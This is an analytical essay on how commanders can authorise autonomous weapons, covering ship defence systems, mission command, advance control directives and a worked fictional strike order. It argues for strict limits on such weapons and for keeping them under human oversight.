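Some attacks leave no time for a person to approve the response. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second covers its last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. Many warships therefore carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can search for incoming missiles, track them, determine whether they threaten the ship and open fire by itself. A sailor puts it into automatic mode and can make it hold fire. In January 2024 the American destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx in the Red Sea against a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile.

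The crew of a warship with Aegis, which connects the ship's radars, computers and longer-range missiles, can order every launch by hand or delegate launches in advance. To delegate, they enter conditions, such as an object's speed, height, course and failure to identify itself as friendly, and set Aegis to launch at whatever meets them unless someone intervenes. The captain then makes her most important decision before any incoming missile appears, when she approves the conditions and decides when to activate them. This is a standing delegation, because it covers objects that nobody has yet seen. She can still veto a launch, but she will often be too late if she relies on the veto to correct badly chosen conditions.

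The arrangement works best at sea, against fast objects approaching the ship. Few harmless things behave like an incoming missile, the crew's lives depend on a quick response, and the gun fires only at objects that approach.

When an automatic weapon fails, it usually fires at something that fits its criteria before anyone can stop it. During the Gulf War in 1991, the Phalanx gun on the frigate Jarrett fired at chaff (metal strips that confuse radar) released by the battleship Missouri, and hit the Missouri. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx locked on to an American aircraft instead of the practice target it was towing, and shot the aircraft down. Both crew members ejected and survived.

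A person should not always give the order to use force. In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. People made the decision to fire. Frightened sailors reported that the airliner was descending towards them, although Aegis had correctly recorded it climbing.

### Authorising a class of targets in an area

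The lieutenant uses the last of the four arrangements when she orders her munition to attack any armoured vehicle of one type on a 400-metre stretch of road. She chooses the type, the place and the time, and the munition selects the vehicle.

The British Brimstone missile was an early weapon of this kind. Its radar seeker can search an area that the aircrew sets before launch and pick out armoured vehicles there without further help. The Royal Air Force could not use it that way in Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a person to choose each target. Britain added a laser seeker so that someone could mark the target with a laser. The missile could still find a tank on its own, but commanders were now fighting among villages and farm traffic and wanted to know which vehicle it would hit.

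Class authorisation is most useful when jamming or distance prevents a communications link, the targets are distinctive and few civilians are nearby. It needs more caution than authorising a ship's gun, even though both allow attacks by type of target. A Phalanx fires only at what approaches the ship, whereas the lieutenant's munition searches for targets, away from anyone who could notice a mistake.

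When a lieutenant orders a munition to strike a type of vehicle in a given area, the typical failure can occur even when every component works. The munition may find a vehicle of the right type in the right place, but friendly troops captured it an hour ago, its crew is surrendering, or medics are using it as an ambulance. The vehicle matches the order, but the lieutenant would never have chosen it. More sensor testing would not reveal the problem, because the sensor identified the vehicle type correctly. A shorter time limit reduces the risk, as does choosing a stretch of road where friendly troops and medics will not go.

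### Hold, tight and free

Armed forces already have a short way to tell many units how sure they must be before they fire. Air-defence doctrine has three weapons control statuses, and infantry leaders use them too:

- *hold*: fire only in self-defence or on a direct order;
- *tight*: fire only at targets positively identified as hostile;
- *free*: fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

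A commander can radio one word, "hold", "tight" or "free", to change when a whole force may fire. Giving machines the same three orders has some appeal, because soldiers already know them and because they settle which way to decide when in doubt. For example, an unidentified aircraft may be fired on under "free" but not under "tight".

Soldiers understand much that the orders "free" and "hold" leave unsaid. A gunner under "free" must still obey the law of war, which treats a person of doubtful status as a civilian. Soldiers learn this in training, but someone has to build it into a machine. "Hold" permits self-defence, which makes sense for a soldier who may otherwise die. It is much less clear that a robot should kill someone to save itself from damage. A commander who puts a robot on "hold" has to specify whom it may protect and whether it may protect itself.

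"Tight" presupposes reliable positive identification, though it seems the natural setting for a machine. Suppose, using invented and generous figures, that a sensor recognises 95 per cent of hostile craft or vehicles and wrongly labels 2 per cent of all others as hostile.

On an uncrewed patrol boat in open sea, with 4 hostile boats and 10 others in range, the sensor will on average label 3.8 of the hostile boats correctly and 0.2 of the others wrongly. About 95 per cent of the boats it labels hostile will be hostile. Above a city with 4 hostile vehicles and 1,000 others, it will again label 3.8 correctly, but it will also label 20 harmless vehicles as hostile. Only 16 per cent of its "positive identifications" will be right, so under the same order most of the attacks in the city would be on the wrong vehicles.

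Results in a real city would be worse than the arithmetic suggests, because walls hide things, the enemy can imitate civilian traffic, and sensors generally perform worse in clutter. People are harder to classify than vehicles, because whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a policeman or a frightened shopkeeper depends on what he is doing and why. At sea, large merchant ships normally broadcast their identity, which helps, although a ship can switch off or falsify the signal. Military transponders are of limited help in either place, because they can confirm that an aircraft or ship is friendly, but the lack of a reply does not show that it is hostile.

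Weapons control statuses are still useful for machines if a force decides beforehand what counts as identification, by which sensors and in what surroundings. "Tight" could then be a sensible order for a patrol boat in a quiet stretch of ocean. In a strait crowded with fishing boats, the considerations are closer to those for a city. In a city, the safer default is "hold", with a person approving each engagement. A force that cannot maintain the communications link needed for those approvals should probably not send the machine there to attack.

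### The case for meaningful human command

Meaningful human command is a defence of delegation to machines, including the kind in which nobody can intervene.

Supporters of dividing authority between people and machines criticise meaningful human control, which Hepworth and colleagues define broadly as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees what a system does and can intervene. They argue that this has two serious drawbacks in war. Supervision depends on a link that an enemy can jam or trace, so the safeguard becomes a weakness. A force that waits for a person also loses the speed it bought the machine for. They also point out that armed forces assign responsibility through command.

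One proposal would keep the machine within behaviour that engineers have tested and certified, and hold the military unit accountable as a team of people and machines under a commander. Its proponents reject the idea of an "accountability gap" because people always make the decisions that lead to the machine's use. That is true, but none of those people may have considered the attack that took place. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how specific the commander's order was.

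Ship defence offers some precedent for letting a commander set the conditions for using force and a machine act within them. A captain who approves the conditions under which Aegis may fire, and then activates them, is commanding the system much more than controlling it, and navies have accepted this for decades. But her sailors stay aboard and can still veto a launch, and the targets are mostly missiles. The precedent is weaker for a munition that searches for vehicles to attack beside a village after its communications link has failed.

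Devitt introduced the term "advance control directive" for a document in which a commander settles beforehand which actions a system may take in a range of situations. Hepworth and colleagues propose a broader version, in which the commander would give the machine an intent and let it work out the actions. The machine could also divide the mission into parts and delegate them to other machines.

The two approaches would differ if a bus stopped next to the lieutenant's target. Under Devitt's approach, the lieutenant or someone on her staff should have anticipated this and written down what the munition must do. Under the other approach, the munition would have to infer from her purpose and limits that it should wait. The best argument for relying on intent is that written instructions will always miss some situations. But testers can check whether a munition obeys an instruction about buses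 far more easily than whether it will draw sensible conclusions from a sentence about keeping armour off the road. For attacks, Devitt's approach seems the better one to start with.

### Which principles a machine can meet

Whether a machine can be a subordinate depends on what mission command requires of subordinates. In a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army, Robert Bunker, a security and counterterrorism specialist, rated machines against the main principles of mission command. Hepworth and colleagues reprinted his ratings and then gave more favourable ones of their own. The table shows Bunker's "yes and no" answers as "partly".

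| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

A commander and a sergeant come to trust each other through shared experience and common beliefs. A commander may become confident that a machine will behave predictably, but the machine does not trust her back, so mutual trust fails. According to AUSA's summary of the paper, Bunker wrote that machines do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice".

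Hepworth and colleagues think that one-way confidence can be enough for a bounded task, and for many tasks it surely is. Pilots rely on an autopilot without needing its confidence in return. But a human subordinate who trusts his commander will tell her when her plan is bad, and one who does not share her purpose may refuse an unlawful order. A commander who uses a machine instead has to get those checks from someone else.

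One-way confidence can also be misplaced. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its programming makes it favour a familiar beacon. The soldiers decide that it is fond of him and start to treat it like the platoon's dog. Their affection is harmless until they trust the vehicle with something that its programming handles badly.

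**Shared understanding** gets a "yes" because a machine can hold a working model of the mission, its limits and its purpose. The label beside it, "functional confidence", is an odd justification, because the confidence is the commander's and she can be very confident in a machine that has misunderstood her.

**Commander's intent and mission orders** get a "yes" because both set goals and constraints without prescribing a method, and software can search for a way to satisfy them. This holds when engineers can express the goal precisely. "Reach the aid post by noon without crossing open ground" is fairly easy to express, but "keep enemy armour off the road" doesn't specify what to do about a tank flying a white flag.

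**Disciplined initiative** means acting without new orders but within the commander's intent. The evidence for this "yes" is a fictional mission in which an uncrewed vehicle carries a casualty. Its commander has told it to consult her before any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, the radio fails and the vehicle goes ahead, and her approval arrives partway through. That is reasonable for a stretcher carrier, but a munition that did the same would be attacking outside its limits because it could not reach its commander, which the American directive forbids. The example therefore does not justify a "yes" for weapons, and because the vehicle is fictional, it does not show that any existing machine could do even what the vehicle did.

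Everyone gives **risk acceptance** a "yes" because machines are good at estimating risks and comparing routes. But estimating a risk is different from accepting it, so it would be more accurate to say that the commander accepts the risk and the machine helps her calculate it. Hepworth and colleagues describe the principle as one that needs commanders and subordinates to trust each other, which they conclude a machine cannot do.

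The longer list of principles includes verification, which only Australian doctrine names. Neither assessment rates machines on verification, though it may be the most useful principle on the list for a commander about to delegate the use of force to a machine.

### Whether a machine has to understand intent

Critics object that mission command works because subordinates understand what their commander wants, and machines do not understand anything. A corporal can tell when following an order to the letter would defeat its purpose. On this view, a machine only matches data against a description, so calling its instructions an "intent" hides the fact that they are an ordinary list.

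Hepworth and colleagues reply that a machine can do without human understanding if it has a functional model of the mission that leads to the right behaviour. Engineers would translate the commander's intent into a structured set of roles, goals, constraints and permitted actions that software can process. The machine would repeat the mission back before starting, much as soldiers do, and report as it went.

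A commander cannot see what a corporal is thinking, so she judges him largely by what he does, as she would a machine. But when he explains her plan back to her, she can rely on his training to cover things neither of them mentioned, such as what to do if the enemy surrenders. If a machine repeats her order correctly, she would still have to know how it behaved in tests that included surrenders.

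Nobody yet has a good way to test for understanding in general. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that research on shared understanding measures only the human side, mostly with questionnaires about how well people understand the machine. The machine's understanding, they write, is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". So the "yes" in their table is best read as a research goal. Until someone reaches it, a lieutenant can delegate to a machine little beyond what testers have seen it do in surroundings like hers.

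### What officers and cadets think

The case for meaningful human command also assumes that armed forces are good at mission command between people, which Neads and colleagues give some reason to doubt. They interviewed 17 serving Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert. They chose officers from headquarters and field units to get a range of views, and asked interviewees what they expected of machines over the decade to 2030 and how that might change command.

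Most officers could see the attractions of machines that could go ahead of soldiers, find the enemy first and give a small army the combat power of a larger one. But they were generally uncomfortable with handing core military functions to fully autonomous machines, and preferred to talk about "optimisation" rather than "replacement". Several had ethical worries about giving machines more autonomy in choosing targets, and some suggested that this might require more human involvement, including ethical advisers alongside the lawyers.

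The officers disagreed about how well their own army practises mission command. One thought that it has "good doctrine but it is the rare officer who practices it", while others thought mission command was alive and well. Digital communications were supposed to help subordinates act independently, but they have let senior officers watch small actions live and interfere in them. Another officer remarked that commanders dislike decision-making processes that are not their own, and are "even less comfortable if decisions are vested in machines". A general who directs a platoon by video may also find it hard to let an autonomous munition operate without interfering while the communications link works.

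The officers thought that trust in a machine has to come from practice and experience, and other evidence in the study suggests that it disappears quickly. People tend to forgive a colleague's mistake more easily than a machine's. On a British exercise, a new digital system displayed out-of-date positions for some friendly units. Staff began checking every position by radio and eventually went back to paper maps.

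Eighteen interviews can show what kinds of worry exist in an army but not how common they are. These interviews took place before the full-scale war in Ukraine made attack drones routine, and some of the officers may have changed their minds since. Interviews also cannot isolate which feature of a machine would make an officer trust it, so researchers use experiments for that. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced weapons and other technology, including their use and oversight, to see how each affected American service members' willingness to work with them.

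Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College and the philosopher Robert Sparrow surveyed future officers for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) to test the common assumption that young people in the armed forces will readily trust AI in war. They distinguished "centaur" teams, in which people direct machines, from "minotaur" teams, in which a machine directs people. Hepworth and colleagues report that the cadets were more willing to deploy in a centaur team.

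The preference may not be fixed. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko said that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions. He also said that senior officers have learned to support technology they do not trust, because the military leadership expects it to be decisive.

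Even in a platoon with one munition, having a soldier approve each engagement can turn into something like a minotaur team, in which machines direct people. If software finds the targets, ranks them and sends them to a soldier who nearly always agrees, the soldier is carrying out the machine's plan, whatever the order says about who is in command.

The survey records what cadets say they would do, and most cadets have never led soldiers in combat, let alone machines. It also measures how much cadets trust machines, not whether the machines deserve that trust. Adam Henschke, another philosopher, made this distinction in the podcast, and Sparrow warned against deferring to young officers merely because they grew up with computers. Lifelong users of a technology may know it well, or they may have stopped noticing its faults.

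## Writing the authorisation for a single mission

The lieutenant has ten minutes and a failing radio, so she will probably give her order aloud or through a menu on a screen. A commander who sends a weapon to search a larger area for longer should write the order down, because nobody can add to it if the link fails.

American policy gives little help with wording an authorisation. Deveraux (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, points out that the Pentagon's directive covers the development and testing of autonomous weapons in detail but has little on how to use them. The directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. Deveraux proposes a checklist for commanders that would cover flight paths, engagement areas, how long a weapon may operate without human contact, and the tactical reason for using it.

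A usable order needs at least nine entries: the purpose, the class of target, the area, the start and expiry, the number of engagements, the conditions that forbid an attack, the events the weapon must report, its lost-link behaviour, and who may amend or cancel the order. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, offer a good way to organise these entries by dividing limits into those on the weapon, on its environment, and on how people supervise it. At a workshop, they tested fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air, and found no combination of limits that suited every mission. Where one kind of limit is weak, the others have to be stricter. If an enemy is likely to jam the link, for example, the commander cannot count on supervision and needs a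 narrower target description and a reliable fail-safe.

### When the attack begins

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to "attacks", and lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. Some think it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues think it begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target description is in danger, even before a sensor detects it.

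Their view is the safer one for a commander to follow when writing an authorisation. If the attack began only when the munition picked out a vehicle, the legal judgement would have to be made at a moment when perhaps nobody could make it. They also insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace limits set at the point of use. Deveraux is more permissive and thinks that a certified staff who plan a lawful engagement have already exercised the judgement that American policy requires. That seems right only if the staff planned this particular attack, with its own area and hour, rather than reusing an earlier order.

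The Geneva talks have produced similar lists. In December 2025 the expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, repeated the limits on targets, duration and scope that the group had recommended in 2023, and also listed a limit on the number of engagements. The final report of September 2026 affirms that the law requires human control and judgement. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Turkey also said at the session, according to a United Nations transcript, that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. If other governments read it the same way, much of the required control will consist of what a commander wrote down before launch.

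### Limits on the weapon

**Purpose.** An order might state that the mission is to stop enemy guns from shelling a river crossing until 07:00. The weapon can make little use of that statement, but it helps the people watching the mission decide whether the attack should continue. The law permits an attack on an object only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If the crossing finishes early, an officer who knows the purpose can see that destroying the guns may no longer offer that advantage, and call off the attack. Without a stated purpose, the mission is likely to continue until its time limit.

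**Target class.** A target description may combine heat, weight, speed, shape and electronic emissions. If the order specifies only "enemy vehicles", the weapon may attack a lorry of a model that farmers also drive. Even a precise description matches only physical features, so the order should limit targets to objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC proposes.

**Area.** Without a boundary, the search can drift into places that nobody has assessed. In 2003 the US Army fired artillery shells in Iraq that released submunitions, each of which scanned a patch of ground roughly 150 metres across for armoured vehicles. They destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. The US Air Force and Army also developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small flying weapon designed to search a much wider area for mobile targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Robert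 Work, a former deputy secretary of defence whom Deveraux quotes, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew.

An authorisation needs a start time and an expiry time. If a weapon starts too early, friendly troops may still be in the area. A weapon with no expiry time keeps searching for targets long after the intelligence behind the order is out of date. Clock times are better than durations, because "fifteen minutes" could be counted from launch or from arrival.

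**Number of engagements.** An aircraft with four missiles and no limit on engagements could attack one vehicle after another in a column. After the first explosion, crews abandon their vehicles and medics arrive, so the commander's judgement about the first strike may not hold for the second. She also needs the number to estimate the total harm to civilians. The entry should state whether a miss counts towards the limit.

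### Limits on the environment

Commanders can sometimes keep civilians away from a weapon. At sea and in the air, they can declare and enforce an exclusion zone. On land, they can put up barriers and warning signs, as armies do around anti-vehicle minefields. Even with these measures in place, they must still judge each attack. Behind enemy lines, where they can do little of this, they have to choose a place and time with few civilians, mark schools and hospitals as places the weapon must not strike, and list the conditions that forbid an attack.

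If the order lists no such conditions, the weapon will attack a tank beside a clinic just as it would one in an empty field. A condition that the sensors cannot detect is nearly as bad as none. "Do not attack if civilians are present" has no effect if the software cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. "Do not attack if any person is between 20 and 150 metres from the vehicle" is cruder and will sometimes protect enemy soldiers, but testers can check whether the weapon follows it.

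### Limits that work through people

**Reporting triggers.** The order should name the events that the weapon must report, such as entering the area, finding a possible target, firing, or developing a fault. Without these reports, the commander may learn of a problem only after the strike. The list should be short, because the operator will stop reading reports if there are too many, and every transmission gives the enemy another chance to locate the weapon.

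If the order does not specify what the weapon does when it loses its communications link, the weapon follows the default its engineers chose, which the commander may not know.

**Amendment and cancellation.** The law requires those who plan or decide on an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If nobody is named to do this, two officers may each assume the other will. It makes sense to let several people cancel an order but only one widen it, because an unnecessary cancellation usually does less harm than an unnecessary attack.

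### Three missions compared

Deveraux applies his ideas to three kinds of near-future mission, all of which depend on better drones than armies now have. In the first, weapons hunt for critical targets deep in enemy territory as part of a larger attack. In the second, a swarm of small drones protects a unit by flying into approaching enemy drones. In the third, loitering munitions deny the enemy a piece of ground, as a minefield would.

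| | Critical targets | Protection | Terrain denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Targets** | Air-defence radars, command posts, long-range artillery | Enemy drones and other aircraft | Armoured or tracked vehicles, or supply convoys |
| **Area** | Suspected enemy positions | A zone around the unit or site | A marked piece of ground or a supply road |
| **Time** | Tied to the larger attack | Set by the time, the threat or the phase of the operation | While the ground matters, with pauses for friendly and neutral traffic |
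| **Supervision** | Often none | An operator with a tablet, until the unit needs him to fight | From a headquarters, if the link allows |
| **Ending** | Return or self-destruct if no target appears | Operator redirects or stops the swarm | Operator switches it off or reassigns it |

The three differ most in the number of engagements, although Deveraux does not discuss this at length. A limit of one would suit many attacks on critical targets but would be useless for protection, because the unit would have no defence against a second drone. For terrain denial, the commander needs some limit, since an aerial minefield might otherwise destroy vehicle after vehicle without anyone at headquarters knowing it had struck.

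The conditions that forbid an attack also change. Around a protected unit, the main worry is that the swarm may struggle to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, especially if the enemy is interfering with the swarm's electronics. A helicopter carrying wounded soldiers would also need protection from attack, whichever side it belonged to.

Some of Deveraux's target descriptions are too loose. An air-defence radar emits a distinctive signal, but he suggests that weapons could identify command posts by looking for tents with heavy electronic emissions, and a field hospital or an aid agency's camp might match that description. On supply roads, he suggests allowing attacks on any group of three or more vehicles, or on a bulk fuel carrier. But families fleeing a battle also travel in groups, and hospitals need fuel for their generators. Boulanin and colleagues would accept a description that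 also covers civilian vehicles, but only if the commander could reliably keep all such vehicles out of the area. Elsewhere, Deveraux mentions a possible ban on attacking wheeled vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian ones, which would cover many supply lorries.

A good description of the target can protect civilians even when nobody is supervising the weapon. During the Cold War, for example, the US Navy's CAPTOR mine lay on the seabed and launched a torpedo when it detected a submarine. Its designers made it ignore surface ships, which protected fishing boats and merchant vessels. Few targets on land are as easy to separate from civilian traffic.

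Deveraux would also vary the level of command that can release the weapon. A division or joint task force would control the most controversial systems, which operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades and sometimes battalions could release the others. He warns that if only the most senior commanders held this authority, troops would rarely use the weapons. The level of command matters less than whether the person who signs the authorisation knows the ground and has time to consider the decision.

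### Devitt's advance control directive

Devitt designed the advance control directive for periods when people cannot intervene because events move too fast, the machine is out of contact, or so little happens for so long that nobody could stay attentive. It is more thorough than a mission order. She modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. Patients began using these in the 1970s to refuse measures such as tube feeding or resuscitation near the end of life.

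A commander authorising a mission and a patient writing a care directive both decide in advance, with time to think, what others will do later, when the consequences may include death. A care directive carries more weight if the patient understood her options and discussed them with doctors over time, and misleading information can undermine it. Similarly, Devitt argues that a commander who received only some of the relevant facts has not made a free decision and cannot bear full moral responsibility for it.

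The analogy with a care directive is imperfect because a commander decides about other people's bodies rather than her own. Devitt replies that the commander still risks legal liability and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something she believes was wrong. Another difference is that doctors and relatives interpret a care directive at the bedside and can ask what the patient would have wanted, while a munition out of contact has nobody beside it to interpret the commander's authorisation in this way.

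Devitt proposes nine contents, and leaves each country to settle the details:

1. a description of the system, including its range, sensors, communications and weaknesses;
2. the terrain, weather and team it needs to work properly;
3. the types of mission authorised and their limits;
4. the laws and policies that apply;
5. the commander's goals, values, directions and attitude to risk;
6. who is responsible for what, separating functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised;
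7. safety procedures;
8. what to do with a damaged machine, including how to recover it;
9. the records that the system must keep for later review.

Most of the details a commander must set for one mission would fall under the third item. Much of the rest would be the same for every mission with the same system, so a force could write it once and attach it to each order. Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to take a lot of work, and later ones to draw on a library of earlier documents and test results.

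To show what people settle beforehand and what they leave to the machine, she goes through eight functions of command listed by the military historian Martin van Creveld. This table condenses them.

| Task | People, before the mission | Machine, during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Gather what they know about both forces, the terrain and the likely weather | Collects current data and detects differences from what they supplied |
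| Assessment | Work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts | Compares its sensor data with those scenarios |
| Decision | Set the options and the conditions that trigger each | Selects an option, allowing for changes such as lost fuel |
| Action | Write the orders and check that the system has processed them correctly | Carries out the planned sequence |
| Monitoring | Adjust the limits after simulated runs | Records its actions and sends the record when contact returns |

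The machine still has many tasks under this scheme, but it does not choose its own objectives or invent new ways to achieve them. In simulation, people can also slow down a fast system, or speed up a slow one, until they can follow its decisions. Devitt argues that if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, the commander should be able to set out the justification in a directive. She does not claim that a directive makes an attack acceptable.

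### Whether restricting the machine is enough

Devitt reports a serious objection to her own proposal. Much evidence suggests that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, although they have helped some patients, including people with dementia and elderly New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is extremely hard to discuss every combination of illness, treatment and prognosis in advance. War is at least as unpredictable, and the enemy tries to make it harder to predict.

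She replies that machines are not people, and their functions can be restricted. Planners may be able to find some functions for which they can foresee acceptable behaviour, and the machine will keep to the agreement and the authorised actions.

Restricting the machine addresses the worry that it will disobey. But on the evidence Devitt gives, medical directives fail largely because the situation turns out differently from what the document anticipated, and restricting the machine doesn't prevent that.

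One of her examples shows the difficulty. A sensor on a ground robot reports with 95 per cent confidence that an enemy truck is in front of it. The figure measures how well the image fits the software's model, which may not match the world. The "truck" could be a set of cardboard wheels put there by the enemy to fool the sensor, or fog could be making the software classify every vehicle as a truck. If a commander had authorised attacks on enemy trucks at 95 per cent confidence or above, the robot could destroy a baker's van in the fog while still acting within its authorisation.

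Restrictions still help. A limit of one engagement means that the system attacks one van in the fog instead of five, and a rule against attacking in poor visibility might prevent that attack too. A second sensor of a different type might expose the cardboard. But somebody has to anticipate the fog and the cardboard, and Devitt acknowledges that it can be hard to know when a system has become untrustworthy.

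Commanders have one advantage over doctors, who have no neutral option when a directive fails to cover the case, since withholding treatment may be fatal. A weapon sent to hunt for vehicles can hold its fire, so its orders can make that the default in any situation they don't cover. This default works less well for a weapon that protects people from incoming drones, and worse still for a machine carrying a casualty, which may do harm by stopping.

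Even for a hunting weapon, the default works only if the sensors register that something is wrong, and in the baker's case they reported 95 per cent confidence. Devitt's reply therefore works only for surprises that the machine can detect. For other surprises, the commander has to choose targets and places where a mistake would do little harm, or keep someone in contact with the machine who might notice the mistake.

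### A one-hour order

Suppose the lieutenant's brigade commander, a colonel, has to get troops across a river while enemy self-propelled guns shell the crossing from open country to the east. He has one armed aircraft that can search for the guns. His order might read as follows.

> **ILLUSTRATION ONLY: A FICTIONAL ORDER**
>
> This order applies only within the aircraft's approved uses and the current rules of engagement.
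>
> 1. **Purpose.** Stop enemy guns from shelling the river crossing, which ends at 07:00.
> 2. **Target.** Tracked self-propelled howitzers of the type shown in Annex A. Attack nothing else.
> 3. **Area.** A box 5 km wide and 8 km long (40 km²), with its corners in Annex A. The aircraft and the target must both be inside it when the aircraft fires.
> 4. **Time.** Search from 06:00 to 07:00 today. Do not fire after 06:58.
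> 5. **Engagements.** At most one. The aircraft carries one missile, and firing it ends the authority to attack, whether or not it hits.
> 6. **Do not attack** if a building or any other type of vehicle is within 150 metres of the target; if any person is between 20 and 150 metres from it; if visibility is below 2 km; if the radar and infrared sensors disagree about the target; or if the aircraft cannot confirm its position or the time.
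> 7. **Reports.** Report on entering the box, finding a possible target, firing, leaving the box, and detecting any fault.
> 8. **Lost link.** If the aircraft loses contact, it may continue under this order for fifteen minutes. If it has not regained contact by then, it must stop searching and return by the southern corridor.
> 9. **Changes.** Only the brigade commander may amend this order. He, the duty officer and the aircraft's operator may each cancel it.
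>
> *Signed: Commander, 4 Brigade, 05:20, after legal advice.*

The box is more than 2,000 times the size of the patch each submunition scanned in Iraq, so the colonel knows far less about what is in it. He may have checked at 05:00 that its tracks were empty, but a car doing 40 km/h crosses the 5 km width in seven and a half minutes. He cannot keep cars out of enemy territory, so entry 6 has to be strict. Extending the search to ten hours would leave much more time between his last check and the attack.

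Entry 6 also partly protects a crew who try to surrender, because the aircraft may not fire once one of them has walked more than 20 metres from the gun. But it does not protect a crew who stand beside the gun with their hands up. If the colonel thinks this is at all likely, he should require an operator to look at the image before the aircraft fires, even though jamming could then prevent the attack.

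Boulanin and colleagues accept that a weapon aimed at objects might not need human supervision in narrow circumstances, if the other limits make its effects sufficiently certain. Whether this order qualifies depends mostly on how empty the box is and how well the aircraft performed in tests of entry 6.

### An ambiguity and its repair

The fault in the order is in entry 8, which does not specify whether the fifteen minutes start again each time contact returns. Jamming can interrupt a link intermittently, so contact may return more than once.

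Suppose the link fails at 06:05 and comes back for two seconds at 06:19, 06:33 and 06:47. If each contact restarts the clock, the aircraft is never out of contact for a full fifteen minutes, so it may keep hunting until the order runs out, by which time the colonel would have been out of touch with it for almost 55 minutes. If the fifteen minutes are a total for the whole mission, it has to turn back at about 06:20.

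The difference matters if he learns at 06:30 that a friendly patrol has strayed into the box. The aircraft is already on its way home under the second reading, but under the first it is still searching, and he has to hope his cancellation gets through in the next two-second gap in the jamming. A human pilot might have noticed the ambiguity and asked what the colonel meant. The aircraft's software already follows one reading or the other, and the colonel may not know which.

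He could replace the entry with this:

> 8. **Lost link.** The aircraft may operate without contact for no more than fifteen minutes in total during this mission. The count does not restart when contact returns. Contact means that the aircraft has acknowledged a message from its operator within the past ten seconds. When the total reaches fifteen minutes, the aircraft must stop searching, must not fire, and must return by the southern corridor. It may resume the search only under a new order.

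His staff then need to check, on a simulator or on the ground, that the aircraft's timer works as the new entry describes. But the change lets an enemy send the aircraft home by jamming the link for a quarter of an hour, and the guns may then go on shelling the crossing.

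## Authorising missions at greater distance and for longer

Suppose the enemy moves the guns back from the river and hides them across a much wider area. The colonel still has one aircraft, and he wants it to search for ten hours instead of one. He could do that by changing two entries in his order, the area and the time. But he chose all the other entries, including the ban on firing near people, for a one-hour search of one box.

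### What grows with distance and time

An aircraft that always searches fresh ground covers an area equal to its speed times the width of the strip its sensor can see times the hours it flies. At 40 km/h, with a strip 1 km wide, the colonel's aircraft covers 40 km² in an hour, which is the area of his original box. In ten hours it covers 400 km². It will also come across about ten times as many civilians, and it could make a mistake about any of them.

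The colonel's information also gets older. A search that runs until 16:00 still relies on the check he made at 05:00, when most farmers were asleep.

Contact becomes harder to keep as distance grows. An aircraft 100 metres above flat ground drops below a ground station's radio horizon after roughly 40 km, which this aircraft could fly in its first hour. A satellite or relay aircraft can extend the link, but it adds another connection the enemy can jam.

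Machines are also more likely to break down during longer missions. If a serious fault occurs on average once every 100 flying hours, the chance of at least one is about 1 per cent in a one-hour mission and almost 10 per cent in a ten-hour mission. At the same rate, a vessel that spends a month at sea is practically certain to have one. An order for a long mission therefore needs to specify which sensors must still work for the system to keep its authority to attack.

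Scharre (2023) points out in a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the Pentagon's directive originally required weapons to keep only to a time limit, and did not add a limit on area until the 2023 edition. That edition also softened the standard of proof for testing and training, which once had to "ensure" that a weapon would keep to its limits and now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that it will.

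### Ten hours and 400 square kilometres

The US Air Force worked out how to estimate the risk of a long search more than twenty years ago, while developing munitions that would search wide areas by themselves. In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques (2002) multiplies the number of objects per square kilometre that could fool the recognition software by the chance that the munition attacks such an object when it meets one. This gives the rate of false attacks per square kilometre. If the objects are scattered at random, the number of false attacks follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare, independent events, and the chance of having none is *e* to the power of −(rate × area searched).

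For the colonel's aircraft, suppose there are 0.05 civilian look-alikes per km² (one in every 20 km²) and the software attacks 1 per cent of those it meets. Both figures are invented. Together they give 0.0005 wrongful attacks per km².

| | One hour | Ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh ground searched | 40 km² | 400 km² |
| Look-alikes met, on average | 2 | 20 |
| Expected wrongful attacks | 0.02 | 0.2 |
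| Chance of at least one | 2% | 18% |

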